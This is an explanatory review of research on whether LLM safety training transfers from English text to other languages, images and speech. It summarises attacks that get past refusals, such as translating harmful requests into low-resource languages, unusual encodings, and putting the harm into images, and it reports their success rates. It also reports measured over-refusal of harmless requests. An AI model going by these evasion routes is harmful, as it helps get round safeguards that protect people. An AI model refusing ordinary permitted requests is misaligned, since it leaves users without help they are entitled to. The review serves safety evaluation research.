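# Does safety training learned in one input channel transfer to others? Evidence from languages, images, speech and code

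## What it means for safety training to carry over to another channel

Developers use safety training to teach a language model to refuse or redirect harmful requests. It comes after pretraining, a much longer stage in which the model learns to predict text from a very large collection of documents. Developers do most safety training with English text, but the finished models also take requests in other languages and as images, speech and code. Each of these forms is a channel. A modality is a broader category of signal, such as text, image, video or audio, so English and Swahili text are two channels in the same modality. Safety training transfers when a refusal learned in one channel also appears in another channel that had no such training.

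Suppose someone asks a chatbot in English how to open the lock on a neighbour's door without the neighbour knowing. A model with English safety training will probably refuse. The same person could ask in Swahili, send a photograph of the door with a short question, ask aloud, or write the question as a comment in code. If the reason to refuse is that an answer would help a burglar, the model should refuse all five versions. English training does not guarantee this, because its examples fit the rule "refuse to help with burglary" and the rule "refuse English sentences about burglary" equally well. Only requests in other channels can show which rule describes the model's behaviour.

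The comparison is fair only if the versions are equivalent requests, and a literal translation does not always ensure that. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint test by government AI safety institutes in ten languages. One prompt was meant to test whether models would help violate the copyright of *The Waste Land*. The Canadian team judged the Cantonese answers by Canadian law, under which T. S. Eliot's copyright had expired in 2016, so the prompt was no longer a request for anything illegal.

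### How safety training works

In supervised fine-tuning, developers pair harmful requests with refusals and train the model to reproduce the refusals. For example, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) put about 28,000 harmful prompts to OpenAI's o1-mini and trained three smaller models on its answers (*Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*). A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. If the next token of the refusal has probability *p*, the training loss at that position is −log *p*, and each update changes the model's weights to increase *p*.

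Preference tuning starts with people, or another model, choosing the better of two answers to the same request. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the best-known version, developers fit a scoring model to these choices and then train the language model to produce answers that score well. The language model generates the answers used in this training, but someone still has to choose the requests, so the training covers only the channels those requests use.

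Both methods change weights that the model also uses for inputs outside the training set. Whether safety training in English improves the response to a Swahili request depends largely on the model's activations, the vectors of numbers that represent the input at each layer. If the English and Swahili requests produce similar activations, an update made for one will tend to affect the other.

Safety research leans as heavily towards English as safety training does. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed nearly 300 publications from the main computational linguistics venues. For 2024, it counted 118 safety papers on English alone and 35 on all other languages or combinations of languages. About half of the English-only papers did not name the language studied.

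### How each channel enters a model

Models process requests in Swahili or Python the same way as requests in English. Software splits the request into tokens, and the model processes them with weights pretrained on at least some Swahili and Python, though the amounts differ enormously. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) groups languages by their share of Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages. It classes languages above 1% as high-resource and those below 0.1%, including Swahili, as low-resource.

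Images usually need extra machinery. *LLaVA-OneVision-1.5* (2025), which documents an open model of the common type, lists three parts. A vision encoder turns the picture into vectors that describe its content. A projector converts those vectors into the form in which the language model represents text, and the language model, or backbone, then reads them together with the words of the question. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026) gives the general scheme, known as late fusion, for any set of modalities. Leaving out the component that produces the output, it is

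LLM({P₁(E₁(m₁)), …, Pₙ(Eₙ(mₙ))}),

where *m* is the raw input, *E* its encoder and *P* its projector. Speech fits the formula with an audio encoder in place of the visual one. Some products instead transcribe speech with separate software before the backbone receives it, in which case the spoken request becomes a text request with possible transcription errors.

The order in which developers build a model matters for safety. *Multilingual Vision-Language Models, A Survey* (2025) observes that they often keep parts of the model frozen while they train the connecting layers. If the backbone had its safety training before the encoder was attached, it learned to refuse without ever receiving an image. Its refusals can work on a photograph only if the projector turns dangerous content into representations close to those that dangerous text produces, and training a projector to support captions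 and general questions does not specifically teach it to do this.

Early fusion trains one network on text and images from the beginning, rather than attaching vision later. According to *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026), the field has increasingly moved in this direction, but *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (November 2026) still describes many multimodal models as text-only language models with vision added. Early fusion exposes the backbone to images, but the model still has to learn to refuse harmful ones through safety training, either directly or by transfer.

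### Mismatched generalization

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposed two reasons why models with safety training still answer harmful requests. One is a conflict between objectives, when a prompt sets the training to follow instructions against the training to refuse. The other is mismatched generalization, which is now the standard name for failed transfer. Pretraining covers a larger and more varied set of inputs than safety training, so a model learns to follow requests in kinds of input that safety training didn't cover, and it doesn't refuse harmful requests there.

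Wei and colleagues tested GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 on text and found that both could follow instructions in unusual encodings that they refused in plain English. They listed translation among the other changes that could have this effect. Developers had claimed that safety training generalizes across languages, and Wei and colleagues saw their result as a reason for caution about how far such claims extend. They also argued that the gap between a model's abilities and its safety training might widen in larger models, which pick up more abilities for the training to cover.

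Harmful answers should be most common in languages that a model understands but has had too little safety training in. A model that cannot read a language at all will give no useful help in it, and a model with thorough safety training in the language will refuse harmful requests. But "safety training did not generalize" describes an outcome that several different faults inside a model can produce.

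### Three steps of a refusal

To refuse the burglary question for the right reason, a model has to understand the request, recognise it as harmful, and produce a refusal. Understanding need only mean that the model can summarise the request correctly, and recognising need only mean that its activations differ measurably between harmful and harmless requests.

Comprehension is the easiest of the three to test. In *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) asked models to state, in English, the goal of a harmful request. Four small models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, recovered 99.2% of the goals from English requests, but only between 10.0% and 48.4% from requests in Igbo, Swahili, Lao and Haitian Creole. A model that mistakes the Swahili question for one about repairing a door may answer helpfully or produce nonsense.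 More refusal examples would help little, because the model cannot tell which requests they apply to. The remedy is more training on the language or, for images and speech, a better encoder.

A model can understand an input without recognizing that it is harmful. *Risk Awareness Injection* (2026) found that the vectors a projector produced from harmful images lay far from the region that unsafe words occupy inside the same language model. A list of unsafe keywords only roughly captures what a model treats as dangerous, but the result is consistent with a model that can describe a photograph without recognizing the danger in it. The remedy for this failure is training that contrasts harmful with harmless content in the channel itself, or a projector that places harmful images closer to harmful text.

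A model can recognize that a request is harmful and still answer it. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (Kompella and Mahajan, 2026) studied Sarvam-30B, a model built for English and the major Indian languages. Harmful requests produced nearly the same internal activity in Hindi or Tamil as in English, yet the model refused less reliably in the Indian languages. The study examined only one model in depth, but *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found a similar separation in other models without changing the language. Harmful instructions that a model went on to answer still grouped with other harmful instructions at one point in its processing. In such cases, the model recognizes harm but does not reliably link it to refusal. Developers may be able to strengthen that link with far less data than teaching it a new language would require, for instance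 by adjusting the refusal direction, which is the difference between average activations for harmful and harmless requests.

A user can't tell whether a model failed to recognise a harmful request or recognised it and failed to act on that, because in both cases the model doesn't refuse. Aziz and colleagues call the two failures "observationally indistinguishable". Researchers disagree about which is more common. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, blame poor recognition, because harmful and harmless prompts are only weakly separated outside English. Aziz and colleagues consider that explanation incomplete, because they could still tell the two kinds of prompt apart in the activations of models that went on to comply. Refusal counts can't settle the dispute, since both explanations predict the same counts.

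A model can also look safe because it fails to understand a request. In experiments by Nawal and colleagues, each harmful request came with a web page that the model could fetch and use. When the four small models fetched the page, the share of harmful answers fell from 64.3% in English to 52.7% in the lower-resource languages. Refusals stayed near 25% while unusable answers rose from 8.2% to 22.0%, so the models were worse at the task in those languages but no more likely to refuse it.

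### Measuring the difference between channels

Studies usually start with a list of harmful requests in English. Wang and colleagues machine-translated theirs into 13 other languages, giving 572 test prompts in each, and collected the models' responses. They translated the responses back into English and used WildGuard, an automatic classifier, to label each one as a refusal or as compliance. The compliance rate is the share of harmful requests that a model does not refuse. Other studies report an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that yield output judged harmful. The refusal gap is the difference in refusal rate between two channels for requests with the same meaning.

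These measures can give different results, as an example with invented numbers shows. A tester gives a model 200 harmful and 200 harmless requests in English, then the same 400 in Swahili.

| Outcome | English | Swahili |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests: refused | 180 | 100 |
| Harmful requests: harmful answer | 14 | 52 |
| Harmful requests: unusable answer | 6 | 48 |
| Harmless requests: refused | 10 | 30 |

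The model refuses 90% of the harmful requests in English and 50% in Swahili, a refusal gap of 40 percentage points. The compliance rate rises from 10% to 50%, but the attack success rate, which counts only useful answers, rises just 19 points, from 7% to 26%, because 48 of the Swahili answers are useless. Now suppose a separate check finds that the model understood every English request but only 140 of the 200 Swahili ones, and that it refused 95 of those 140. Among requests it understood, the Swahili refusal rate is 68%, and the gap shrinks to 22 points. Nearly half of the original gap came from poor comprehension, which more refusal training would not fix.

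The bottom row of the table shows over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, which is 5% in English and 15% in Swahili. This row is needed because a developer could close the refusal gap by making the model refuse nearly everything in Swahili. If further training raised Swahili refusals to 90% for harmful requests and 80% for harmless ones, the gap would be zero, but the model would be of little use to Swahili speakers. Aziz and colleagues therefore subtract the refusal rate for harmless requests from the rate for harmful ones and call the difference selectivity. In the invented example, selectivity is 85 points in English and 35 in Swahili, and the further training would reduce the Swahili figure to 10. Aziz and colleagues found a similar problem when they tested AdaSteer, an existing method that alters a model's activations while it runs. It refused so many harmless requests in low-resource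 languages that its average selectivity was 6.8 points.

Their results for unmodified models show the more usual pattern. Across three models, the refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 87.9% in high-resource languages to 43.9% in low-resource ones, where the refusal rate for harmless requests averaged only 9.8%. The low-resource figure is an average, so it can hide a language in which a model does much worse. Yong and colleagues point to Vicuna, an early open chatbot, whose harmlessness score averaged 69.3 out of 100 over ten languages but was 18.4 in Bengali.

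All these figures depend on who or what labels the answers. Studies with thousands of answers almost always use another language model as the judge, and its accuracy varies by language. In the test by the government institutes, the judge and human annotators disagreed on 18.9% of Japanese answers, 15.0% of Telugu, 10.6% of Mandarin and 8.3% of French. Kiswahili, which has relatively little data, was not among the six languages with more than 5% disagreement, so the amount of data a language has does not fully explain the errors. The most common cause of disagreement was an answer that opened with a warning and then gave the harmful help, which the judge often marked as acceptable. The human labels were also inconsistent, as four reviewers of the Korean answers disagreed with one another in several cases and some changed their minds on a second reading.

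Other checks have had better results. *Targeted Interpretable Safety Neuron Enhancement for Multilingual Vision-Language Large Models* (2026) reports average agreement above 92% between its judge and human annotators on 1,280 samples in ten languages. Zhang and colleagues found a 4.6% discrepancy on 300 answers, but for low-resource languages their annotators read machine translations into English, so they could not have noticed anything the translation lost or corrected. Nawal and colleagues measured the effect of translation by labelling the same answers in the original language and in English. In lower-resource languages, the labels matched for 72.4% to 94.7% of answers. Few studies run such checks. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of 33 papers, found that most used a single judge model and relied too readily on its verdicts.

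Errors of this size can create or erase a five-point gap between, say, French and English. They are unlikely to explain the 44-point fall that Aziz and colleagues measured, because the judge in that study agreed with human labels on 92.5% of 600 audited answers. When the judge was wrong, it more often mistook another kind of answer for a refusal than the reverse, so the true refusal rates are probably somewhat lower than the published ones.

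## The same harmful request in different languages

Most evidence on transfer between languages comes from translating harmful English requests and comparing refusal rates. *Lost in Translation?* (2026) calls this method imperfect but "still the clearest way to study how harmful intent moves across languages".

Equal refusal rates across languages do not prove that safety training transferred. A model that refuses equally often in English and German may have carried over its English training, or its developer may have trained it on German refusals too. A gap in refusal rates can also mislead, because poor translation or comprehension can contribute to it. Dahir (2026) points out in *SomaliBench Eval* that models may have seen popular English test prompts during safety training but have almost certainly never seen the Somali versions, so part of a gap could come from familiarity with the English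 test.

### GPT-4 in 2023

In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) machine-translated 520 requests from AdvBench, a public list of harmful instructions, into 12 languages. Annotators sorted GPT-4's answers into refusals, answers that engaged with the request, and unclear output. GPT-4 engaged with fewer than 1% of the requests in English, but with 53% in Zulu, 43% in Scots Gaelic, 29% in Hmong and 16% in Guarani. In the other eight languages, the rate ranged from 0.6% in Italian to 13.3% in Bengali.

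The best-known figure from this work, 79%, is higher than any of these because it combines the four low-resource languages. A request counts as successful if GPT-4 engaged with at least one of the four versions, so 79% is the success rate for an attacker who tries all four. The average for a single language is 35%.

The lower rates for Hmong and Guarani don't mean that GPT-4 was safer in those languages. It refused only 5% of the Hmong requests, and about two-thirds of its answers in both languages were unclear. Often it just named the language or translated the request into English.

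Deng, Zhang and colleagues had native speakers translate 315 harmful requests into nine languages for *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (2023). GPT-4 gave unsafe answers to 1.0% of the requests in English, 3.6% in high-resource languages and 10.2% in low-resource ones. The older model behind ChatGPT did so for 0.6%, 4.3% and 14.9%. The low-resource languages were Bengali, Swahili and Javanese, and this choice probably explains much of the difference from the 35% average above. In Bengali, which both studies tested, GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 12.7% of the human-translated requests and 13.3% of the machine-translated ones. The studies used different requests, but the similar rates suggest that bad machine translation was not the main cause of the Bengali failures.

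### Compliance rates in small open models

Most later studies use open models, whose weights anyone can download. Wang and colleagues gave their 572 translated requests to Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B and Google's Gemma-2-9B. The table gives the compliance rates in percent.

| Language | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.9 | 9.6 | 0.4 |
| French | 2.3 | 12.4 | 1.9 |
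| Spanish | 2.4 | 8.7 | 2.6 |
| Italian | 2.6 | 9.6 | 1.0 |
| Dutch | 3.0 | 16.1 | 1.7 |
| German | 3.5 | 13.5 | 1.4 |
| Russian | 3.8 | 9.6 | 2.6 |
| Arabic | 6.1 | 16.3 | 3.8 |
| Polish | 9.1 | 12.4 | 2.4 |
| Thai | 10.0 | 21.0 | 4.5 |
| Chinese | 11.9 | 14.9 | 3.1 |
| Japanese | 25.0 | 22.2 | 5.4 |
| Korean | 29.2 | 23.4 | 7.9 |
| Yoruba | 82.9 | 74.0 | 56.6 |

In the western European languages, Llama and Gemma refused almost as reliably as in English. All three models did much worse in Yoruba, the one clearly low-resource language in the set. But the amount of training data cannot explain all the differences between languages, because Llama complied more often in Japanese and Korean than in Thai or Polish. Compliance also varied by model, and in Korean Llama complied nearly four times as often as Gemma. Wang and colleagues call a language safety-aligned for a given model if the model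 reliably refuses harmful requests in it, so a language can be safety-aligned for Gemma and not for Llama.

Wang and colleagues tested only one low-resource language, Yoruba, so they could not tell whether it was typical. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, repeated their procedure with Qwen2.5-14B and added three languages. The model complied with 4.9% of harmful requests in English, 24.7% in Belarusian, 61.5% in Yoruba, 87.9% in Bashkir and 92.0% in Tajik.

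This order matches the languages' resources more closely than their numbers of speakers. On a 0-to-5 scale of available data and tools, Belarusian scores 3, Yoruba 2, and Bashkir and Tajik 1, although Tajik has more speakers than Belarusian. Belarusian may also benefit from its similarity to Russian, in which the smaller Qwen model complied no more often than in English.

However, some of the answers counted as compliance were harmless. In Belarusian, Qwen did not refuse 24.7% of the requests, but the automatic judge found harmful content in answers to about 16% of all requests.

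### Whether the model understood the request

Llama-3.1-8B complied with 82.9% of the Yoruba requests from Wang and colleagues, but it looks much safer under another scoring rule. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (Anyanwu, Lemofouet and colleagues, 2026) found harmful content in only 11% of the model's Yoruba answers, compared with 34% of its English ones. The two studies used different prompts and defined failure differently. In the second study, Llama refused none of the Yoruba requests, but only 8% of its answers showed that it had understood the request.

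Anyanwu and colleagues wrote or adapted 400 harmful requests for a Nigerian setting and gave them to six models in English, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin. Two native speakers per language scored a sample of 2,160 answers separately for harm and understanding. The table shows the percentages for English and Yoruba.

| Model | Refused, English | Refused, Yoruba | Harmful, English | Harmful, Yoruba | Understood, English | Understood, Yoruba |
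|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 69 | 55 | 13 | 6 | 98 | 92 |
| GPT-4o mini | 47 | 1 | 18 | 41 | 50 | 72 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 38 | 0 | 16 | 31 | 74 | 31 |
| Aya-101 | 5 | 0 | 60 | 25 | 68 | 28 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 21 | 0 | 34 | 11 | 82 | 8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 34 | 1 | 13 | 1 | 99 | 8 |

Qwen3-32B had the lowest attack success rate in Yoruba, with 1% harmful answers, but it could hardly read the requests, so this result is not good evidence of safety. GPT-4o mini is the clearest case of failed transfer. It understood most of the Yoruba requests, almost never refused, and gave more than twice as many harmful answers as in English. Its English comprehension score of 50% is probably too low, because it refused 47% of the English requests, and a short refusal gives an annotator little evidence that the model understood.

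Poor comprehension does not fully explain the other models' safety failures. Llama-3.3-70B understood 31% of the Yoruba requests, gave harmful answers to 31%, and refused none. The annotators scored harm and understanding independently, so the harmful answers may not all be ones where the model understood the request, but the figures suggest that it usually gave harmful help when it did. In English it understood 74% of the requests and gave harmful answers to 16%.

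Nigerian Pidgin is a cleaner test because it shares much of its vocabulary with English. Qwen3-32B understood 87% of the Pidgin requests, and its share of harmful answers rose from 13% in English to 28% in Pidgin. Llama-3.3-70B refused about as often in Pidgin (36%) as in English (38%), but its share of harmful answers rose from 16% to 31%. Many of its English answers avoided harm without refusing outright, and fewer of its Pidgin answers did, so the refusal rate alone would not have shown the increase in harmful answers.

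Dahir found a similar mixture in Somali. He gave four small open models 100 harmful requests in both English and Somali and sorted the answers into refusals, compliance and unclear text. Llama-3.1-8B refused all 100 requests in English. In Somali it refused 7, complied with 12 and produced unclear text for 81. Qwen2.5-7B refused 96 in English and 25 in Somali, where 71 of its answers were unclear. Excluding the unclear Somali answers, Qwen refused 86%, close to its English rate, while Llama refused only 37%. These percentages are based on just 29 answers from Qwen and 19 from Llama, but they suggest that two large refusal gaps can have different causes.

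Dahir then tried 50 harmless requests to see how well the models handled ordinary Somali. Llama and Aya-23-8B, Cohere's multilingual model, each gave a helpful answer to 2% of them, and Qwen to none. Aya also refused 34% of the harmless requests but only 5% of the harmful ones, so its refusals in Somali had little to do with harm. Gemma-2-9B was the most capable, answering 32% helpfully. It refused the most harmful requests, 60 out of 100, but it also wrote all nine of the harmful answers that were in coherent Somali. One person translated the prompts, checked the judge and labelled the harmless set, so the smaller differences need confirmation.

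Some studies filter out nonsense automatically, but the filters can be too weak. In *Minionese*, Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) translated 385 requests into 17 languages and discarded answers that were very short, contained invalid characters or were in the wrong language. Nearly every answer passed. Llama-3.1-8B had an average attack success rate of about 8% in the best-resourced languages and 100% in Yoruba, and they concluded that the differences were real safety failures. But they counted every answer that was not a refusal as a success, and their filter did not check whether answers addressed the request. In Dahir's harmless test, 90% of Llama's answers were mainly in Somali but only 6% were on topic, so a language detector would have accepted most of them. The 100% rate in Yoruba therefore shows that Llama did not refuse, but it is weak evidence of how much harmful help Llama gave.

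### Translation errors and local context

Translation software can also change the request before the model receives it. Wang and colleagues checked for this by translating their prompts back into English and measuring how close they were in meaning to the originals. Yoruba scored 72, where 100 means identical, and the other languages scored between 82 (Thai) and 91 (Dutch). This check can miss errors, because an awkward Yoruba sentence may still translate back into good English. Ivanova read through her translations herself, but she doesn't know the three languages she added, only Russian, Turkish and Farsi. She is least confident about Bashkir, which has many Russian loanwords but a different structure.

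Small changes in wording can greatly change how often a model complies. Ifebi and colleagues put some prompts through an extra round of machine translation, into English and back. This raised Aya-Expanse-8B's compliance rate from 14% to 51% for Korean requests, and Llama's from 15% to 48% for Hindi requests. Differences of that size between two languages could therefore come partly from the translator. Translation errors can also make a model look safer than it is. In the GPT-4 tests, Yong and colleagues found answers that took "script", in a request for a hacking script, to mean the script of a play.

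Translation also affects the scoring. *AfriGuard* (2026) compared refusals in ten African languages with refusals of the same prompts in English. With an existing classifier, models appeared to refuse few unsafe requests in most of the African languages and more in English. A new classifier found higher refusal rates in the African languages, perhaps because it could process longer texts without cutting them off. Models tend to split words in these languages into more tokens than English words. Dahir counted 2.2 to 2.5 tokens per word in Somali and about 1.1 in English, so a fixed token limit cuts off more of a Somali answer.

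Even a perfect translation keeps the assumptions of the English test. A request about an American agency or ethnic stereotype may mean little in Lagos or Seoul, and the test omits the dangers that people there face. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) therefore sets out 25 types of harm for each country, based on that country's institutions, online platforms and laws. It describes LinguaSafe, another multilingual benchmark, as a mix of translated prompts, prompts adapted to a local setting, and prompts written by native speakers. Adapted and native prompts are more realistic, but they make languages harder to compare because the request changes along with the language.

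Local content can matter even in English. More than half of the prompts in the Nigerian study were new. The models did worst on cultural stereotypes and discrimination, where 44% of the Pidgin requests produced harmful answers. Requests for harmful instructions, such as how to carry out an illegal act, produced them 27% of the time in both English and Pidgin. A benchmark of mainly requests for instructions would therefore have underestimated the problem.

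In *ROK-FORTRESS*, Lee, Maurya and colleagues (2026) separated the effects of language and setting. They took 670 requests tied to American people and institutions, most of them with persuasive or disguised wording, and prepared each in English and Korean, with both an American and a Korean setting. Human experts replaced the details but kept the harmful intent. Each answer received a score from 0 to 100 for how much serious harm it would enable. Changing the setting from American to Korean lowered the score by about 4 points on average. Changing the language from English to Korean lowered it by about 10, measured on a separate set of requests without local references.

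This contradicts most earlier work. Lee and colleagues note that CAGE, another benchmark, found Korean-adapted prompts more successful than literal translations. CAGE covers broader types of harm and uses prompts written by a language model, so both results may be right for the material they tested. Lee and colleagues also suspect that their own prompts became less effective in Korean, because red-teamers had refined the wording against American models.

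*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) compared literal translations of harmful requests with locally worded versions in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. The two versions produced very similar activations in the models, and both lacked most of the refusal signal that English requests produce. In these languages, at least, local wording does not seem to restore the refusal signal lost in translation.

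### Larger and newer models

Larger models usually have smaller gaps. In *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026) tested two sizes of Llama 3.1 in 12 European languages, with 1,400 harmful requests in each. The attack success rate fell from 33.7% for the 8-billion-parameter model to 7.4% for the 70-billion-parameter model in Slovenian, and from 34.6% to 5.6% in Latvian. Across the six languages they class as low-resource, it averaged 18.5% for the small model and 4.4% for the large one. A language model wrote the requests separately in each language instead of translating them, so the comparison between sizes is more reliable than the comparison between languages.

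*CultureGuard* (2025) also found the largest gaps in small models, and safety was usually weakest in Hindi and Japanese. Factors other than size also matter, since Gemma-2 was about as safe in other languages as in English at both 9 and 27 billion parameters.

The government institutes' test of Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (27B) also found moderate differences. Vij and colleagues report that the share of acceptable answers in every language stayed within roughly 10 to 15% of the English result. On privacy requests, English scored about 8 points below the best other language for one model and 14 points below for the other. When only one of the Cantonese and English answers was acceptable, it was as likely to be the Cantonese answer as the English one.

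The gap can reverse for leading models from late 2025. Lee and colleagues removed the disguises from their prompts and asked for the harmful content directly. Five closed models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, complied on average 4.5 percentage points less often in Korean than in English. Five open models, including DeepSeek V3.2 and Llama 4, complied 6.0 points more often in Korean, which is the familiar pattern. Lee and colleagues think the closed models treat Korean itself as a sign of risk. Their developers may also have trained them on Korean refusals, in which case the result would not be evidence of transfer.

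Extra caution in another language can also make models refuse harmless requests. Some models in the Korean study refused up to twice as many harmless requests in Korean as in English. Over-refusal can be much worse in small models. *IndicSafe* (2026) found that a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model refused 61.6% of harmless prompts in Punjabi, while GPT-4o and Grok 3 had the lowest rates among the models tested. Newer models almost never refuse ordinary medical questions. In *HealMed* (2026), GPT-4o refused 2.0% of questions in Zulu and 1.5% in Swahili, while GPT-5.4 refused 0.06% across nine languages and Gemini 3 Flash refused none.

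Korean has far more training data than Zulu or Tajik, so small refusal gaps in Korean don't show how newer models behave in low-resource languages. The best counterexample to the 2023 results is Gemini 2.0 Flash in the Nigerian study. It understood 92% of the Yoruba requests, refused 55% and gave harmful answers to 6%, half its English rate. GPT-4o mini, also a commercial model, gave harmful answers to 41% in the same test. A model can therefore understand a low-resource language and refuse harmful requests in it, but Google has not published the information needed to tell whether Gemini learned those refusals from English or from training in Yoruba.

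## The same harmful request as an image, as speech or as code

Equivalent versions of a request are harder to make across modalities than across languages. The burglary question translates closely into Swahili, and a speaker can read it aloud word for word. A photograph of the neighbour's door becomes a request only when someone adds a question, and researchers can put the harmful purpose in that question or only in the picture. Image studies differ in this choice, which explains much of the disagreement between them.

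### Images

*MMALIGNER* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared refusal rates for 972 harmful requests from MM-SafetyBench, a public benchmark that has two versions of each request, one with text alone and one with text and an image. The table gives these rates in percent.

| Model | Text only | Text and image | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 41.6 | 0.6 | −40.9 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 30.4 | 4.0 | −26.3 |
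| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 82.0 | 49.8 | −32.2 |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 76.2 | 49.3 | −27.0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 83.0 | 57.0 | −26.0 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 69.0 | 46.9 | −22.1 |

Refusal rates for the four open models, listed first, fell by 31.6 points on average. Aziz and colleagues found a larger difference of 44 points between high- and low-resource languages, though they tested other models and requests. The losses vary more as a share of each model's original refusals. LLaVA-1.5 lost nearly all of its refusals, while the two closed models lost about a third of theirs.

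A picture can make a request vaguer, which might justify a lower refusal rate. Zhang and colleagues checked for this in two ways. First, they had GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini-3-Flash compare the two versions of each request, and the models rated 97% and 98% of the harmful pairs as having the same intent. Second, they had GPT-5.4-mini classify the answers that the open models gave when they did not refuse the version with an image. On average, 61% addressed the harmful intent, 31% addressed part of it, and 7% were off topic.

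Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models perceived the intent and that their safety mechanism failed. The checks make poor comprehension an unlikely explanation, but they don't show that the two versions were equally explicit, because a judge that sees both can use the text to interpret the picture. The answers alone also can't show whether the models failed to recognize the request as harmful or recognized it and still didn't refuse. Some of the answers were probably of limited use to an attacker, since only 25% of LLaVA-NeXT's answers fully addressed the intent.

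#### Varying the text and the image separately

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, tested ten open vision-language models with 2 to 32 billion parameters. They combined each of 472 harmful intents with three types of question and eight image conditions, which gave about 11,300 prompts per model. The question was the harmful request itself, an unrelated harmless question, or a fixed neutral question about the activity in the image. The image conditions were no image, a blank, random noise, an ordinary photograph, a harmful picture, and the harmful request written out in three visual styles. GPT-4o labelled each answer as a refusal or compliance.

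The table gives refusal rates in percent for four of the combinations. In the last column, the harmful request appears as plain printed text inside the image.

| Model | Harmful question, no image | Harmful question, harmful picture | Neutral question, harmful picture | Neutral question, request written in image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 90.7 | 76.9 | 62.1 | 78.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 85.6 | 95.6 | 56.3 | 72.3 |
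| Qwen3-VL-8B | 97.0 | 98.1 | 89.2 | 95.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 97.8 | 96.8 | 88.7 | 97.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6 | 98.1 | 93.4 | 100.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B-Thinking | 98.5 | 97.5 | 50.8 | 93.9 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 92.3 | 91.5 | 57.8 | 89.2 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 90.9 | 87.4 | 55.4 | 87.1 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 94.5 | 99.5 | 89.1 | 99.5 |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 79.2 | 67.8 | 10.4 | 61.7 |

When the question itself was harmful, adding a harmful picture made little difference in most models, and the average refusal rate fell from 92.6% to 90.9%. The largest drops were in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and GLM-4.1V. In about half of the cases where Qwen2.5-VL-7B switched from refusing to answering, it mentioned the picture first. Qwen3-VL-2B refused more often with any image, even a blank one. In this test, a blank image lowered the refusal rate by more than two points in only two of the ten models, although Zhang and colleagues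 cite earlier work in which a blank image was enough to elicit harmful answers.

When the question was neutral and the harm was in the picture, refusal rates instead ranged from 10.4% to 93.4% and averaged 65.3%. When the harmful request was written in the image, they ranged from 61.7% to 100% and averaged 87.5%. A request written in the image is the closest match to a typed one because it uses the same words. In seven of the ten models, the refusal rates for the two were within 5 points of each other.

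The gap therefore depends on which channel carries the harm. Most of these models refuse a harmful typed request whatever image comes with it, and most can read harmful words inside an image and still refuse. Refusals drop most when the danger is in what the picture shows. Some of that drop may not be a safety failure, because a harmful picture with a neutral question is less specific than a typed request, and some pictures may fit several intentions.

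Both teams tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and 370 of the 472 intents also came from MM-SafetyBench, so the two results can be roughly compared. The model's refusal rate fell by 32 points in the test by Zhang and colleagues. In the test by Li and colleagues, it fell by 14 points when a harmful picture accompanied the harmful question and by 29 points when the picture accompanied the neutral one. The 32-point drop is closer to the 29-point drop, which suggests that much of the harmful content in the MM-SafetyBench pairs is in the image.

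Li and colleagues' selection of requests also raised the refusal rates for text. They kept a request only if at least eight of the ten models refused it as plain text, which cut 992 candidates to 472. This filter removed borderline requests, on which an image might have more influence. The 972 pairs probably include more borderline requests, because Qwen2.5-VL-7B refused 82% of the requests in those pairs as text, compared with 91% of the requests that passed the filter.

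Early training on images does not seem to determine how often a model refuses harmful pictures. Four of the ten models (the two versions of Qwen3.5, Gemma 4 and GLM-4.1V) are natively multimodal rather than text models with vision added later. These four include both the model that refused harmful pictures most often and the one that refused them least often. The two versions of Qwen3.5 refused typed requests almost equally often, but the version that reasons before answering refused 50.8% of harmful pictures, while the other refused 93.4%.

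#### Harmless questions and older models

Images also made models refuse harmless questions more often. The ten models refused between 0.9% and 6.1% of these questions without an image, and between 3.5% and 41.6% with an unrelated harmful picture. In some models the content of the picture hardly mattered. Qwen2.5-VL-7B refused 18.6% of harmless questions with a harmful picture and 18.4% with an ordinary photograph. The content mattered more for Qwen3-VL-32B, which refused 24.8% with a harmful picture and 8.8% with an ordinary photograph.

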